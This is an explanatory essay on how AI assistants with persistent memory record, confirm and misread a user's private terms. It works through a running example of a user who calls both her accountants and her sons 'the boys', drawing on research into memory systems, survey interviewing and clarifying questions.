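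Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, built a system for reference games that keeps three lists of pairings between terms and objects: those it has committed to, those still under negotiation, and those it has ruled out. Since pacts do not carry over between partners, a family account would need a set of lists for each person. The pairing of "the boys" with the accountants could then be committed to on Dana's lists and ruled out on her husband's.

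The rule is less strict for a team. If three designers in a studio have each called the same file "the short deck", the assistant can reasonably expect the fourth to know the name, just as people in the groups of four came to expect this of each other. It should still have evidence from several people first, because one designer using the name 30 times shows only that this designer likes it.

**Work and home need separate meanings.** Suppose Dana has said "the boys" eight times, four times for her accountants while doing her invoices and four times for her sons while planning the weekend. If the assistant counts all eight uses together, the weak prior gives a 0.47 chance that she means the accountants, so the term looks ambiguous even though she has used it consistently in each setting. If it counts them separately, the chance is 0.84 for messages about work and 0.04 for messages about home.

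Separating terms by setting has less direct evidence than separating them by partner, because most of the experiments changed the partner and kept the setting the same. Hawkins and colleagues suggest testing one partner across several settings as future work. Their model can include groups between the individual and the whole population, which they think might explain why people switch between ways of speaking.

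Settings also overlap. Dana might write "ask the boys if they can do Thursday, I've got parents' evening" during a conversation about tax. The assistant should treat a label such as "work" as making one meaning more likely, without ruling out the other. It can use the project or folder she is in as a first clue, then check whether the rest of the message fits.

### When the assistant is the new partner

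Sometimes the assistant changes while Dana stays the same. In the experiments, a new partner was visibly a different person who had missed the earlier conversation. A new version of a model is harder to classify because it may have the same name, chat window and memory entries as the old one. Dana may not notice the change, so she will keep writing "the boys" and expect the new version to understand.

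To her, the assistant is the same partner, so it should keep using her terms. But the new model may interpret an old entry differently. "Dana's boys handle the invoices" might have been clear to the previous version, which had the original conversation, while the new one takes it to mean that Dana's sons help with the business. The new version should treat its reading as untested and tell her that reading the first time a mistake would matter.

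An assistant that has imported memories from another company's assistant is closer to a new partner who has been given notes. In March 2026 Google launched a tool for moving memories into Gemini. According to Gaertner, the user copies a prompt from Gemini into the old assistant, pastes the answer into Gemini and clicks "Add memory". In Google's demonstration, the pasted text is titled "User Onboarding Memory Log" and describes itself as "a durable synthesis".

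Such notes can still be useful. Shintel and Keysar showed people a video of a speaker naming objects. Some watched it with the speaker, so both knew that the names were now familiar, and others watched alone. When the speaker later used different names, both groups were slower to find the objects, by about the same amount. People who watched alone had learned the speaker's terms without agreeing to them. Gemini is in a similar position after an import, because it has a record of what Dana calls her accountants but has never used the phrase with her.

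However, a synthesis can easily leave out how often Dana used the phrase, whether she ever confirmed the old assistant's reading, and which setting it came from. If her husband had used her old account, the log might also list his meanings as hers.

Gemini should therefore use the import as a starting estimate and count its own evidence from zero. It might start with a 0.7 chance that "the boys" are the accountants, instead of 0.2. With a weak prior, two clear uses would raise that to 0.9. It should not ask who the boys are as though it had never heard of them, because Dana imported her memories to avoid such questions. It can write "I've drafted this to your accountants" the first time, and adopt "the boys" once she has seen that it has the right people.

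## Recording a user's term in memory

The memory entry "Dana calls her two accountants 'the boys'" is enough for an assistant that only drafts Dana's work emails. It is not enough if her husband uses the account, if she writes about her sons, or if a new model has the entry but not the conversation it came from. A fuller entry has seven parts.

| Part | Entry for "the boys" | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
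| Form | "the boys" | Finding the entry when Dana types the phrase |
| Referent | Dana's two accountants, with their contact details | Knowing whom to email |
| Setting | Dana's messages about work; at home she means her sons | Keeping the two meanings apart |
| Proposed by | Dana | Knowing whose word it is |
| Evidence of uptake | 3 March: she wrote "my two accountants, the boys as I call them". 10 March and 2 April: she sent emails to the accountants after seeing the addresses | Judging how far to rely on the meaning |
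| Last confirmed | 9 June 2026: she replied "yes, that's who I mean by the boys" | Knowing how old the evidence is |
| Status | Established | Telling a settled term from a suggestion |

Suppose a summary reduces all this to "Dana works with the boys". The summary uses the phrase without defining it, so a later model could again take the boys for her sons. It also leaves out who chose the phrase, and whether and when she confirmed its meaning. This could be worse than having no entry, because a search for "the boys" will find the sentence and the assistant may treat it as the answer.

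Each time an assistant rewrites an entry, it can introduce more errors. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) tracked entries as two models repeatedly merged and reworded them, and measured the share that had changed whether something was described as planned, uncertain or real. By the fourth round, that share had risen from 16% to 78% with one model and from 12% to 93% with the other. The set of entries also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole rise.

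### What each part has to hold

A recorded term should refer to something the assistant can act on. *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) presents a smart-home controller that does this with names like "the front light". It copies the name from the user's message, attaches it to a device on the home's list and keeps a separate store for each person in the household. If it cannot tell which device the user means, it asks and saves nothing.

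In 100 simulated conversations, Trail handled 75.6% of the requests that depended on memory. The small language model it is built on, which has 4 billion parameters, handled 42.5% when given the full conversation history. A stronger model would probably make better use of the history. A home also has a complete list of its devices, but Dana will sometimes use a name for something that isn't on any list.

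The setting matters because some words refer to different people or things when the user's circumstances change. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had labelled three people "neighbor" in three separate files. After the user moved from Bali to Montreal, the agent counted all three as current neighbours, though two lived in Bali. It got the answer right when the researchers told it to file neighbours by place. Similarly, a "boys" label on the accountants' records would give the wrong result on Saturday morning.

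The evidence should include the messages themselves or links to them, and it often needs more than one message. Liu and Zhao examined 400 entries that models had written from long test conversations. The passages the models cited failed to support 43% of the entries in one collection and 51% in the other. In about 60% of those cases, other passages from the earlier history supplied the missing support. For "the boys", the explanation is in a message from March and the best confirmation is in one from June, so an entry that cited only the latest use would seem less well supported than it is.

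*Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares memory systems and reports that Mem0 loses the source of a fact when it updates the fact, and that Memobase deletes its sources. *Eywa* (2026) points out that even a well-kept source shows only where a claim came from, not whether it is true. If Dana once joked that her cats were "the boys in accounts", the assistant could quote her exactly and still be wrong about who she usually means by the phrase.

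### From proposed to retired

*Private Etymology* (Ueno, 2026) describes a similar record for expressions that a person and an AI companion come to share. "Private" means particular to the two partners, not secret, and the "etymology" is the history of how they arrived at the meaning. The concept paper includes a small prototype, and its main example is a raccoon emoji that stands for an absurd mishap nobody could have prevented.

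Ueno gives an expression one of six states. "The long deck", the assistant's name for Dana's full portfolio, could pass through all of them:

- **Proposed:** the assistant suggests the name, and Dana has not taken it up.
- **Negotiated:** she asks whether it includes the new covers, and they agree that it does.
- **Emerging:** she uses the name once, for the right file.
- **Established:** she has accepted it outright, or has used it successfully often enough to rely on.
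- **Contested:** she objects that the name now makes the portfolio sound bloated.
- **Retired:** they stop using it.

A term can return to an earlier state, and a contested term can become established again after a repair. Ueno does not say how many uses turn an emerging term into an established one. The states still separate ignored proposals from confirmed information, whereas the personal agents tested by Chen and colleagues usually stored ignored proposals as confirmed.

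The full record can also include the expression's tone and where it may appear. Both details would help with "the boys", because an affectionate nickname reads oddly in a complaint about an accountant's mistake, and Dana may not want it in a notification on her locked phone.

### Who decides what to save

Ueno's prototype shows the latest shared symbol, one to three characters long, on the face of an Apple Watch. A language model first classifies what happened in the conversation. Fixed code then adds up points and decides whether to save the symbol. The model is not allowed to give a confidence figure or make the decision, so its expressed confidence cannot cause a symbol to be saved.

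| What happened | Base score | Can the symbol be saved? |
|---|---|---|
| The user reused the symbol | 70 | Yes |
| The user explicitly agreed to it | 65 | Yes |
| The user asked for it | 60 | Yes |
| The user corrected it | 60 | Yes |
| The user defined it | 55 | Yes |
| The assistant proposed it | 20 | No |
| The model inferred it from context | 10 | No |
| The user withdrew it, or there was no evidence | 0 | No |

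The code adds 25 points if the user chose the form, 20 if they corrected the meaning, 15 if they accepted a particular proposal, 15 if they showed that they liked the symbol, and 10 for repeated reuse. It ignores any bonus that doesn't fit the type of evidence. A new symbol needs 80 points.

The prototype handles symbols, but the same arithmetic could apply to a phrase. If Dana writes "I call my two accountants the boys", the phrase gets 55 points because she defined it and 25 because she chose its form, for a total of exactly 80. If she agrees to "the long deck", that phrase also gets 80, with 65 points for her agreement and 15 for accepting a proposal. If the assistant suggests "the long deck" and she doesn't respond, the code cannot save it, even with every bonus in the list, which would take the total past 100.

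No base score reaches 80 on its own, so in practice the points system requires something the user did and at least one supporting detail. That rule is sensible, and a designer could write it without using scores.

Fixed code makes the decision consistent, but the rule still depends on the model's classification, and the code can't detect when that is wrong. Suppose Dana writes "ask the boys about Thursday", meaning her sons, and the model records this as another use of her name for the accountants. The code would add 70 points for reuse and 10 for repetition, and save the wrong meaning.

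Ueno describes the scores as design heuristics and reports no trial of them. The ranking is also questionable. It scores reuse above explicit agreement, but people in Brennan's experiments often adopted a word just because the computer had used it. The prototype keeps only the latest symbol and its timestamps, so nobody has tested the full record or its six states.

### Jarvis and the one-night budget

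*Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for a voice assistant that keeps talking while other models work on the user's requests in the background. The assistant adds a fact to the user's lasting profile only if the user explicitly states a lasting fact about themselves or asks it to remember something. A decision model chooses between options that the code has written, and the code saves the fact only if the model gives that choice a probability of at least 0.8. This threshold isn't comparable to Ueno's 80, which is a total of points.

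In their example, a user who normally spends forty dollars on snacks says "only sixty tonight". Jarvis records the sixty dollars with that evening's task and leaves the usual forty in the user's profile. Dana could make a similar exception by writing "for this invoice, the boys just means the senior partner". An assistant that saved this as a general rule would leave one of her accountants out of every later email to "the boys".

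Under the Jarvis rule, "I always call my accountants the boys" would qualify for the profile, but "Email the boys at the accountancy firm" would not, because it is a request and states no lasting fact. Jarvis keeps past tasks in a separate store, so it might find the email there later. Its profile records are either active or superseded, so there is no status for a term that the user and the assistant have only partly agreed on.

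Wang and colleagues also compared Jarvis with Qwen Audio Agent, which keeps short notes by default. On 80 questions about recorded conversations, Jarvis averaged 4.19 out of 5 and Qwen Audio Agent averaged 1.45. They attributed the gap to Jarvis storing what both speakers said, while the short notes lost the details. This is a good reason to keep Dana's own words next to any summary. The comparison doesn't show whether the 0.8 rule saves the right facts, because the questions tested recall.

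### How a record goes wrong

**An assistant can mistake its own repetition of a term for the user's agreement.** If it uses "the long deck" in four chats, it may later review those chats and mark the term as established, although Dana never wrote it. Recording who used the term each time prevents this. Linking each recorded use to its original message also helps catch double counting. Shutova and colleagues found an agent that had entered one payment twice, as "drinks" and as "beers at the pub".

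An assistant can invent an origin for a user's term. If Dana asks why she calls her accountants "the boys", a model can easily make up a believable story about two young men just out of college. Once that story is in memory, it looks like a factual account. Ueno's record labels each origin by its source, with separate labels for origins the model inferred and origins nobody knows. The assistant may offer a guess if it says it is guessing, but it should not store the guess as a shared account until the user confirms it.

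**The assistant can record an inference as if the user had stated it.** In an example from Liu and Zhao, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The memory entry described her as "actively building" the academy with her friends' support. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace such errors to storing everything as the same kind of text. Their system keeps quotations separate from claims and requires every claim to point to a quotation. It averaged 48.3 on a test of long conversations, against 40.7 for the next best system, though it also searched its memory differently. For Dana, the assistant should keep "Dana wrote that the boys are her accountants" distinct from "the boys are probably her accountants, because the message was about tax".

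**The assistant can coin too many terms.** Ueno warns that users may feel the assistant is giving them homework. If it names every file and recurring task, Dana has to learn its vocabulary to follow its replies. She already has a name for most things that matter to her, so the assistant should rarely need to propose one.

### Strict or loose admission

A strict rule keeps out bad entries but also loses good ones. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) provides two measures for this trade-off. Admission precision is the share of saved entries that are correct, and admission recall is the share of correct candidates that get saved.

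ChatGPT's memory is one of the less strict, since it usually saves information without being asked. Saving only on command would have lost nearly all the updates that Zaman and Hoque examined, probably including many accurate ones. Jarvis would keep more, because it also accepts plain statements of fact, but people don't often define their terms. Dana may well use "the boys" for a year without defining it. The conversations in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), a test of assistants' memory, are based on the assumption that people typically reveal personal information incidentally.

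In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to write memory entries from generated conversations and compared them with entries that people had checked. The models captured between 8% and 24% of what they should have. A strict rule would discard some of the little they did capture.

Asking another model to screen the entries does not help much. Of Liu and Zhao's 391 entries with a clear verdict, 313 had support in the history, so saving everything would have given a precision of 80%. They tried three screening models with three procedures each, and on their figures the best combination raised precision to only 86%. Depending on the combination, the screeners let through between 59% and nearly 90% of the unsupported entries. More thorough checking can also make a model reject valid entries. When Liu and Zhao added four extra details to check, all of them true, one model's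 acceptance of valid entries fell from 93% to 3%, while another's hardly changed.

They also measured the harm from each kind of mistake. On questions that depended on a particular entry, a distorted version raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one by 93 to 99.5. Missing entries did slightly more harm in this test, but the model could not ask anyone for the missing information, whereas an assistant can ask Dana if it notices that something is missing. It may not notice when the phrase is as ordinary as "the boys", so a strict rule does not guarantee safety either.

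It is better for the assistant to save a term early, before it can fill in all seven parts of the entry, but to be strict about when it relies on the saved meaning. When Dana writes "email the boys at the accountancy firm", the assistant can save the likely meaning as emerging, mark it as inferred, and leave "last confirmed" blank. The entry should become established only through something Dana does, such as confirming the meaning or sending a correctly addressed email after seeing the recipients, and fixed code should enforce this rule. This approach fails if the model that later reads the entry ignores its status, so the status has to appear alongside the meaning every time the assistant retrieves it.

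### Keeping a meaning without its history

The evidence for what a term means can be more sensitive than the term itself. Suppose Dana calls her accountants "the boys" because nurses used that name when the accountants visited her each week in hospital, where she was being treated for depression. She may want the assistant to remember what the phrase means without storing how the nickname began.

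Ueno's design allows this, with one operation that deletes the origin and keeps the current meaning. People similarly keep using a family joke after forgetting how it started. Dana's entry would keep its form, referent, setting and status, but its evidence would shrink to one line, "Dana confirmed this meaning on 9 June 2026", with the origin marked as unknown.

Once Dana deletes the history, the assistant can no longer go back to the first explanation if a doubt arises. It can make up for most of this loss by asking her to confirm the term's current meaning at the time of deletion, which gives it one recent piece of evidence with nothing private in it.

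Deleting the story from the entry is not enough if a background summary still mentions the hospital, or if the assistant can still find the original chat by searching. A process that began reading the chat before the deletion can also finish afterwards and write the details back. Jarvis uses a marker to stop any extraction already under way from restoring facts the user has cleared. If Dana later asks where the nickname came from, the assistant should tell her that it has no record.

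## Misreadings that neither side notices

An assistant can have an accurate record of what Dana means by "the boys" and still misread her. Suppose she is working on her business accounts and writes "put £300 aside for the boys in March", meaning her sons' school trip. The assistant finds an entry saying she calls her accountants "the boys", which fits a conversation about work, and adds the money to accountancy fees. The total for March is the same, so Dana sees the figure she expected and closes the chat without noticing the mistake.

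A silent misreading is a wrong interpretation that neither the user nor the assistant notices at the time. A clarifying question could prevent it, but someone has to doubt their interpretation before asking one, and people who misunderstand each other often have no doubts.

### Everyday words in survey interviews

Some of the best evidence comes from government surveys, which have written definitions for ordinary words such as "job" and "furniture", so researchers can check whether people understood a question as intended. In *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) had 55 professional interviewers telephone 109 people, who answered 12 survey questions about fictional characters. Half the cases were straightforward. For example, Pat babysits for one family and has one job. The other half were complicated. If Pat babysits for several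 families, the official definition still counts that as one job, but many people would count several.

Some interviewers had to leave the meaning of each question to the respondent. Others could explain it in their own words, on request or whenever they suspected a misunderstanding. In straightforward cases, nearly all answers were correct in both groups. In complicated cases, accuracy was 27% without explanations and 87% with them.

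Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, interviewed 227 people about their own homes and purchases twice, roughly a week apart. Interviewers did not explain the questions in the first interview, but could do so in the second for about half the respondents. One respondent first said that five people lived at home, counting a sister who was a student. When the second interviewer explained that people away at college did not count, the respondent changed the answer to four.

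| Study and measure | Could interviewers explain? | Matched the official definition | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schober and colleagues: answers in complicated cases | No | 27% | 3.4 minutes |
| | Yes | 87% | 11.5 minutes |
| Conrad and Schober: purchases people listed in the second interview | No | 57% | 5 minutes |
| | Yes | 95% | 9 minutes |

The explanations took a lot of time, and much of it was wasted. In a transcribed sample of the home interviews, respondents gave the same answer as before on 76% of the questions that interviewers had explained.

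But interviewers could not rely on respondents to ask. In the home study, they encouraged people to ask if they had the slightest doubt, but in the transcribed sample people asked for clarification on only 4% of questions. People asked more often in the laboratory, but still on fewer than half of the complicated questions. Someone who thinks a lamp is furniture has no reason to ask what "furniture" means, even though the official definition excludes lamps.

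Effort and embarrassment may also stop people from asking. Conrad and Schober's *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* describes an experiment in which respondents could click on highlighted words to see definitions. They did so often if the researchers told them the definitions were essential for accurate answers.

Speech offers some clues that typed chat lacks. A 2012 study that Conrad summarises in *Conversational Interviewing* found that answers with hesitations such as "um" were less reliable, both face to face and by telephone. Dana's typed message would look the same whether or not she had paused over it.

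These error rates do not carry over directly to an assistant, because survey definitions can be stricter than everyday usage and half the laboratory cases were deliberately complicated. But the studies show that agreement on easy cases can hide a disagreement about meaning. Suppose Dana uses "the short deck" to mean the portfolio without her children's illustrations, while the assistant takes it to mean the 12-page portfolio. Both descriptions fit the same file until she adds two pages, so four successful uses before then would not reveal the difference.

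### Why a wrong reading feels right

Speakers find it hard to hear their own words as ambiguous, because they already know what they mean. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud and try to convey one meaning of each. One example was "Angela shot the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man could have the gun. Schonwlad's *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* reports that 40 speakers each read 16 such sentences to a listener. The researchers had warned the speakers that the sentences were ambiguous.

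Listeners misunderstood 39% of the time, and they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Speakers thought they had succeeded with 46% of the sentences that listeners misunderstood, and thought they had failed with only 12% of those that listeners understood. (Schonwlad words the 46% the other way round, but that version is impossible given the other two figures.) Overall, speakers expected to be understood about 72% of the time but were understood only 61% of the time.

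In a second experiment, overhearers who knew the intended meaning listened to recordings and did not systematically overestimate how well the speakers had conveyed it. So knowing the intended meaning does not fully explain why speakers overestimate their clarity, and people seem to judge a message less accurately when it is their own. Dana may therefore be a poor judge of whether "put £300 aside for the boys" is clear.

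Listeners can also feel that they understand a speaker when they have very little information. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes an experiment in which Chinese listeners thought they had identified a speaker's meaning 85% of the time, 41 percentage points more than they had. American listeners who knew no Chinese also overestimated how well they understood recordings of the same speakers.

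Familiarity can make this worse. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated their understanding of a speaker more when they heard Spanish, which is close to Italian, than when they heard a Chinese dialect. They were more confident with Spanish, and that confidence helped explain the error. Similarly, a familiar phrase like "the boys" may be riskier than an odd codename.

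### Friends and spouses

*The closeness-communication bias* (Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people make fewer of these mistakes with someone they know well. A director told a partner which objects to move in a grid, but could not see some of the objects that the partner could see. When the director said "the mouse", for example, the partner might see both a computer mouse and a toy mouse hidden from the director. The partner should have ruled out the toy, since the director could not have meant it.

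Partners moved the hidden object on 24% of trials with a friend and 15% with a stranger. They looked at it about equally often in both cases but were slower to correct themselves with a friend, which suggests that they made less effort to consider what the friend could see.

The same researchers also asked 24 couples, married for an average of 14 years, to convey particular meanings with phrases such as "What have you been up to?", which could express interest or suspicion. Listeners chose from four possible meanings. Speakers were more confident that their spouse would understand them (6.3 out of 10 on average) than that strangers would (5.0). Spouses were also more confident than strangers that they had understood, but they were no better at choosing the right meaning. Neither speakers' nor listeners' confidence was related to their accuracy.

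Partners who share a lot of knowledge can also rely too much on private names. In a 2007 experiment, Wu and Keysar had directors memorise names for 24 shapes, while their partners learned either 6 or 18 of the names. Live Science's *Study: Familiarity Can Muddle Communication* reports that directors knew how much their partners had learned. Directors with the better-informed partners used names more often, sometimes ones the partner didn't know, while the other directors tended to describe the shapes. The better-informed partners were twice as likely to ask for clarification.

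Those partners could tell when they did not know a name, but if Dana uses "the boys" in a new sense, the assistant already has a meaning for it and may not ask what she means. Months of successful emails could also lead her to explain and check less. None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, so this is a prediction, but it gives designers a reason not to reduce every check as a relationship gets longer.

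### What chat logs show

Language models have tended to go along with whatever a user takes for granted. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) illustrate the problem with the question "How old is the king of France?" A listener who answers "65" lets the speaker go on believing that France has a king. Linguists call this accommodation, which means adjusting one's assumptions to fit what someone else has presupposed. It is usually helpful, because people can't justify everything they presuppose. But when Dana writes "the boys", the assistant may accommodate her by assuming the phrase has an obvious referent and picking one.

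An early study by Shaikh and colleagues in 2024 found that models often presumed common ground. The models were 77.5% less likely than people to produce grounding acts, such as asking clarifying questions and acknowledging what the other party has said.

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to label each message in real conversations from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, compared with 6% for users. Users made 15.6 times as many follow-up requests as assistants. In 45% of their turns, assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for.

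In a third set of conversations, where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns. But users corrected the human assistant in only 3% of their turns, compared with an average of 18% in the AI logs. The human assistants may have understood more without asking, although their tasks were different and the two sets are hard to compare directly. Designers should therefore not judge an assistant by how many questions it asks.

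Early failures predicted later ones. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn would correct or restate something was 12% at the start, but 30% if the previous turn had done so. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. A vague or difficult request could produce several failures in a row, so this doesn't prove that one failure causes the next.

It was also hard to predict trouble from a user's message alone. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to do this, and it scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used its predictions to collect 1,740 opening requests, including some where an assistant should clarify or follow up. The models they tested, including o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so only 2% of the time on those requests. When the researchers added a prompt to clarify or follow up where the small model predicted a need, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% on the whole test,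 while models without this help averaged 23%. So the right instructions could change the behaviour, and the older rates may not describe today's much stronger assistants.

### What memory adds

An assistant without memory would probably have added "the boys: £300" to Dana's budget, which is vague, but she could still understand it later. An assistant with memory writes "accountancy fees: £300" and may add the firm's name and the date of its next invoice. The details about the firm may all be correct, but they make the assistant's guess look like knowledge, even though they come from the memory entry and are not evidence of what Dana meant this time.

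The assistant's reply can also hide the mistake. "I've set aside £300 for the boys" fits both meanings, so Dana can't tell which one the assistant used unless it also names the budget category.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan et al., 2026) measures how well models decide when a memory applies. Its test, RPEval, pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. For each pair, a model must choose whether to ignore the preference, use it alongside more general suggestions, or let it determine the answer. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. The preference is about music, so a search would easily find it, but an assistant that followed it would recommend something that keeps the user awake.

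| Correct choices | Ignore the memory | Use it alongside other suggestions | Let it determine the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models were bad at ignoring irrelevant memories, even though they were prompted to judge whether each memory applied. When a request came with three to eight irrelevant preferences, people ignored all of them 75% of the time. The models did so at most 12% of the time, and GPT-5 never did.

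Feng and colleagues think more capable models may be worse at ignoring memories because they attend more closely to everything they are given. Their results are mixed, since the small Qwen model did worst with a single irrelevant preference. They also found that models tend to reuse words already in their context. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, stored words such as "reunion" and "lively" pushed the answer towards a party. An entry containing "accountants" could similarly push the reading of a message about a school trip towards accountancy.

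RPEval shows that finding a relevant-looking memory and deciding whether to use it are separate skills, and that a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Its scores don't estimate how often an assistant would misread "the boys", because it tests preferences rather than private names and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

To improve that decision, Feng and colleagues designed a method called RP-Reasoner. It considers several things the user might want and asks how the user would have phrased each one:

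P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

Here i is a possible intention, q is the request and m is the memory. The first term on the right is how likely the user would be to phrase that intention this way. The second is how likely the intention is, given what the assistant remembers. RP-Reasoner ranks the possible intentions on each term, adds the two ranks for each intention and chooses the one with the lowest total.

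In tests on failures from a large commercial assistant, the method handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt. Adding a reminder to check whether memories applied reduced the figure to 13%, so designers should test such a reminder before relying on it.

The ranking method has a weakness when there are only two possible readings, as with "the boys", because RP-Reasoner would choose at random whenever the two rankings disagreed. Suppose Dana's memory entry makes the accountants more likely, but "put aside" sounds more like money for her sons. Each reading then ranks first once and second once, so both total three. A designer could use such a tie as a warning that the assistant should not decide silently.

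### Signs that appear later

Some misreadings show up in what users do next. Shaikh and colleagues distinguish a repair, where the user directly corrects the assistant, from a reformulation, where the user rewords the same request. Reformulations made up an average of 5% of user turns in the AI logs. If Dana writes "put £300 aside for the boys" and then "add £300 for my sons", she has corrected the assistant without saying that anything was wrong. An assistant that only carries out the second request may leave the first £300 in accountancy fees, where it had put the money by mistake.

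A user may also close the chat and start again. Among repeat WildChat users, 10.7% of sessions began with a correction or rewording of a request from the previous 30 minutes. Starting a new chat used to reliably clear a misunderstanding because the model kept nothing from the old chat. With persistent memory, the memory entry that led to the mistake can cause it again, so the assistant should compare a repeated request with the earlier one before relying on that entry.

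Edits are useful evidence when the assistant can see them. If Dana moves the £300 from accountancy to family spending without comment, she has probably rejected the assistant's reading. Changing a recipient, a file or an amount is better evidence of what she meant than changing "Dear" to "Hi". But if she copies a draft into her email program and changes the recipient there, the assistant won't see the change.

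An abandoned task is harder to interpret. Dana may stop replying because the answer was right, because she has given up, or because her phone rang. Giving up is more likely if she returns the next day with the same request or does the work herself. The assistant should not count her silence alone as another successful use of "the boys".

All these signs depend on Dana noticing that something is wrong, even if she never mentions it. She noticed nothing wrong with the £300, so she left no rewording, edit or abandoned task to find. The mistake may still conflict with another record. If the accountants charge £240 for March and the budget shows £540, an assistant that compares the two will find £300 with no matching invoice.

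## What a clarifying question costs the user

The assistant could have avoided the £300 mistake by asking Dana, "Is that for your sons or your accountants?" She could have answered in a word or two, but she would have had to stop and read the question, and it would have annoyed her if she had explained the same thing a minute earlier. She might also have checked the finished budget less carefully because she had just answered a question about it.

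### Time and interruption

Some questions take more work to answer than others. Dana has to write a description if the assistant asks "Who are the boys?", but only has to pick one if it asks "Your sons or your accountants?" *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a design tool that switches between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions for this reason.

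A clarifying question disrupts the user more when the work can't continue without an answer. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that people searching the web can skip a question and go straight to the results, which may not be possible when the system only speaks. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send ten emails and goes to lunch. If it stops at the second one to ask about "the boys", the other eight will still be unsent when she gets back. It could send those eight first and hold back only the one it's unsure about.

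Counting questions is a crude way to measure this burden. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, give each question a cost instead:

cost = 1 + (1 − r ÷ 20) + (1 − v ÷ 10)

A language model scores each question on r, how easy it is to read and answer (0 to 20), and v, how much it was worth asking (0 to 10). A question gets a high v only if the assistant needs the answer for the task, the user can supply it, and the assistant can't find it in the conversation or look it up.

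Suppose Dana has just explained who "the boys" are, and the assistant asks, "Who are the boys?" The question might score 20 for readability but 0 for value, giving it a cost of 2. "The short deck now has 20 pages. Should I send that or the old 12-page version?" takes longer to read, but only Dana knows the answer. It might score 15 for readability and 10 for value, giving it a lower cost of 1.25.

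To test the measure, two professional annotators compared pairs of simulated conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one that scored higher on the measure more tiring 75% of the time. The value score alone predicted their choice almost as well, at 74%, while the number of words in the questions was little better than chance, at 57%. Pointless questions seem to tire people more than long ones. But the annotators only read the conversations, and someone who has to answer the questions may mind their length more.

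Zhang and colleagues also limited eight models to one, two or three questions per customer-service task. This reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, but a limit of one question lost about half the benefit of asking, and a limit of three lost a fifth. Some models gained much more from their questions than others. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked none, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher.

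### Being asked again

People resent repeating what an assistant should already know. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), 12 of 19 people who used a companion with memory said it had forgotten something they had told it. One complained, "I have to list it all over again." Another saw an improvement only after correcting it two or three times.

*Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports that seven blind participants were frustrated at having to restate their screen reader, its version, their operating system and their browser before asking an AI tool anything. If they left these details out, they risked getting Mac shortcuts for a Windows computer. By contrast, a user of the stress-management chatbot in *MEM-STRESS* (2026) liked not having to explain much about how they were feeling.

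The Conversation's *How often do people forget things about one another?* describes a diary study in which people reported being forgotten roughly seven times in two weeks, with personal details making up almost half of the lapses. According to the University of Aberdeen's *Forget about it*, people usually make excuses for whoever forgot, but being forgotten still has a small negative effect. Dana may not feel hurt when software forgets who "the boys" are, but she has less reason to excuse it because the company promised it would remember.

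The assistant can word its question to show Dana that her earlier explanation wasn't wasted. If it asks, "I know you call your accountants 'the boys', but this looks like a school trip. Is the money for them or for your sons?", she can see what it remembers and why it is asking anyway.

It also avoids offering Dana an easy "yes". Jäckle and Eggs (2014), in *Dependent interviewing and sub-optimal responding*, studied a survey that reminded people of their previous answer about welfare benefits before asking about their current situation. Some of the reminders were wrong, and a large proportion of people confirmed them anyway. "Are the boys still your accountants?" is quick to answer, but Dana's "yes" may only mean that she wants to get on with her work.

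### Checking less afterwards

A question can make someone more willing to accept a bad answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing earbuds or planning a night in New York. Each task had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a choice the task left open. Half the participants answered two questions about the open choices before seeing the assistant's response, while the others got a response straight away.

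One of the three responses met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. In a task about buying a smart lock, for example, the lock had to be installed within a week. The assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install it themselves or have someone else do it. One faulty response followed that preference but recommended an arrangement that would take two weeks. Participants could see the requirements on screen throughout.

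| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time evaluating it afterwards | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
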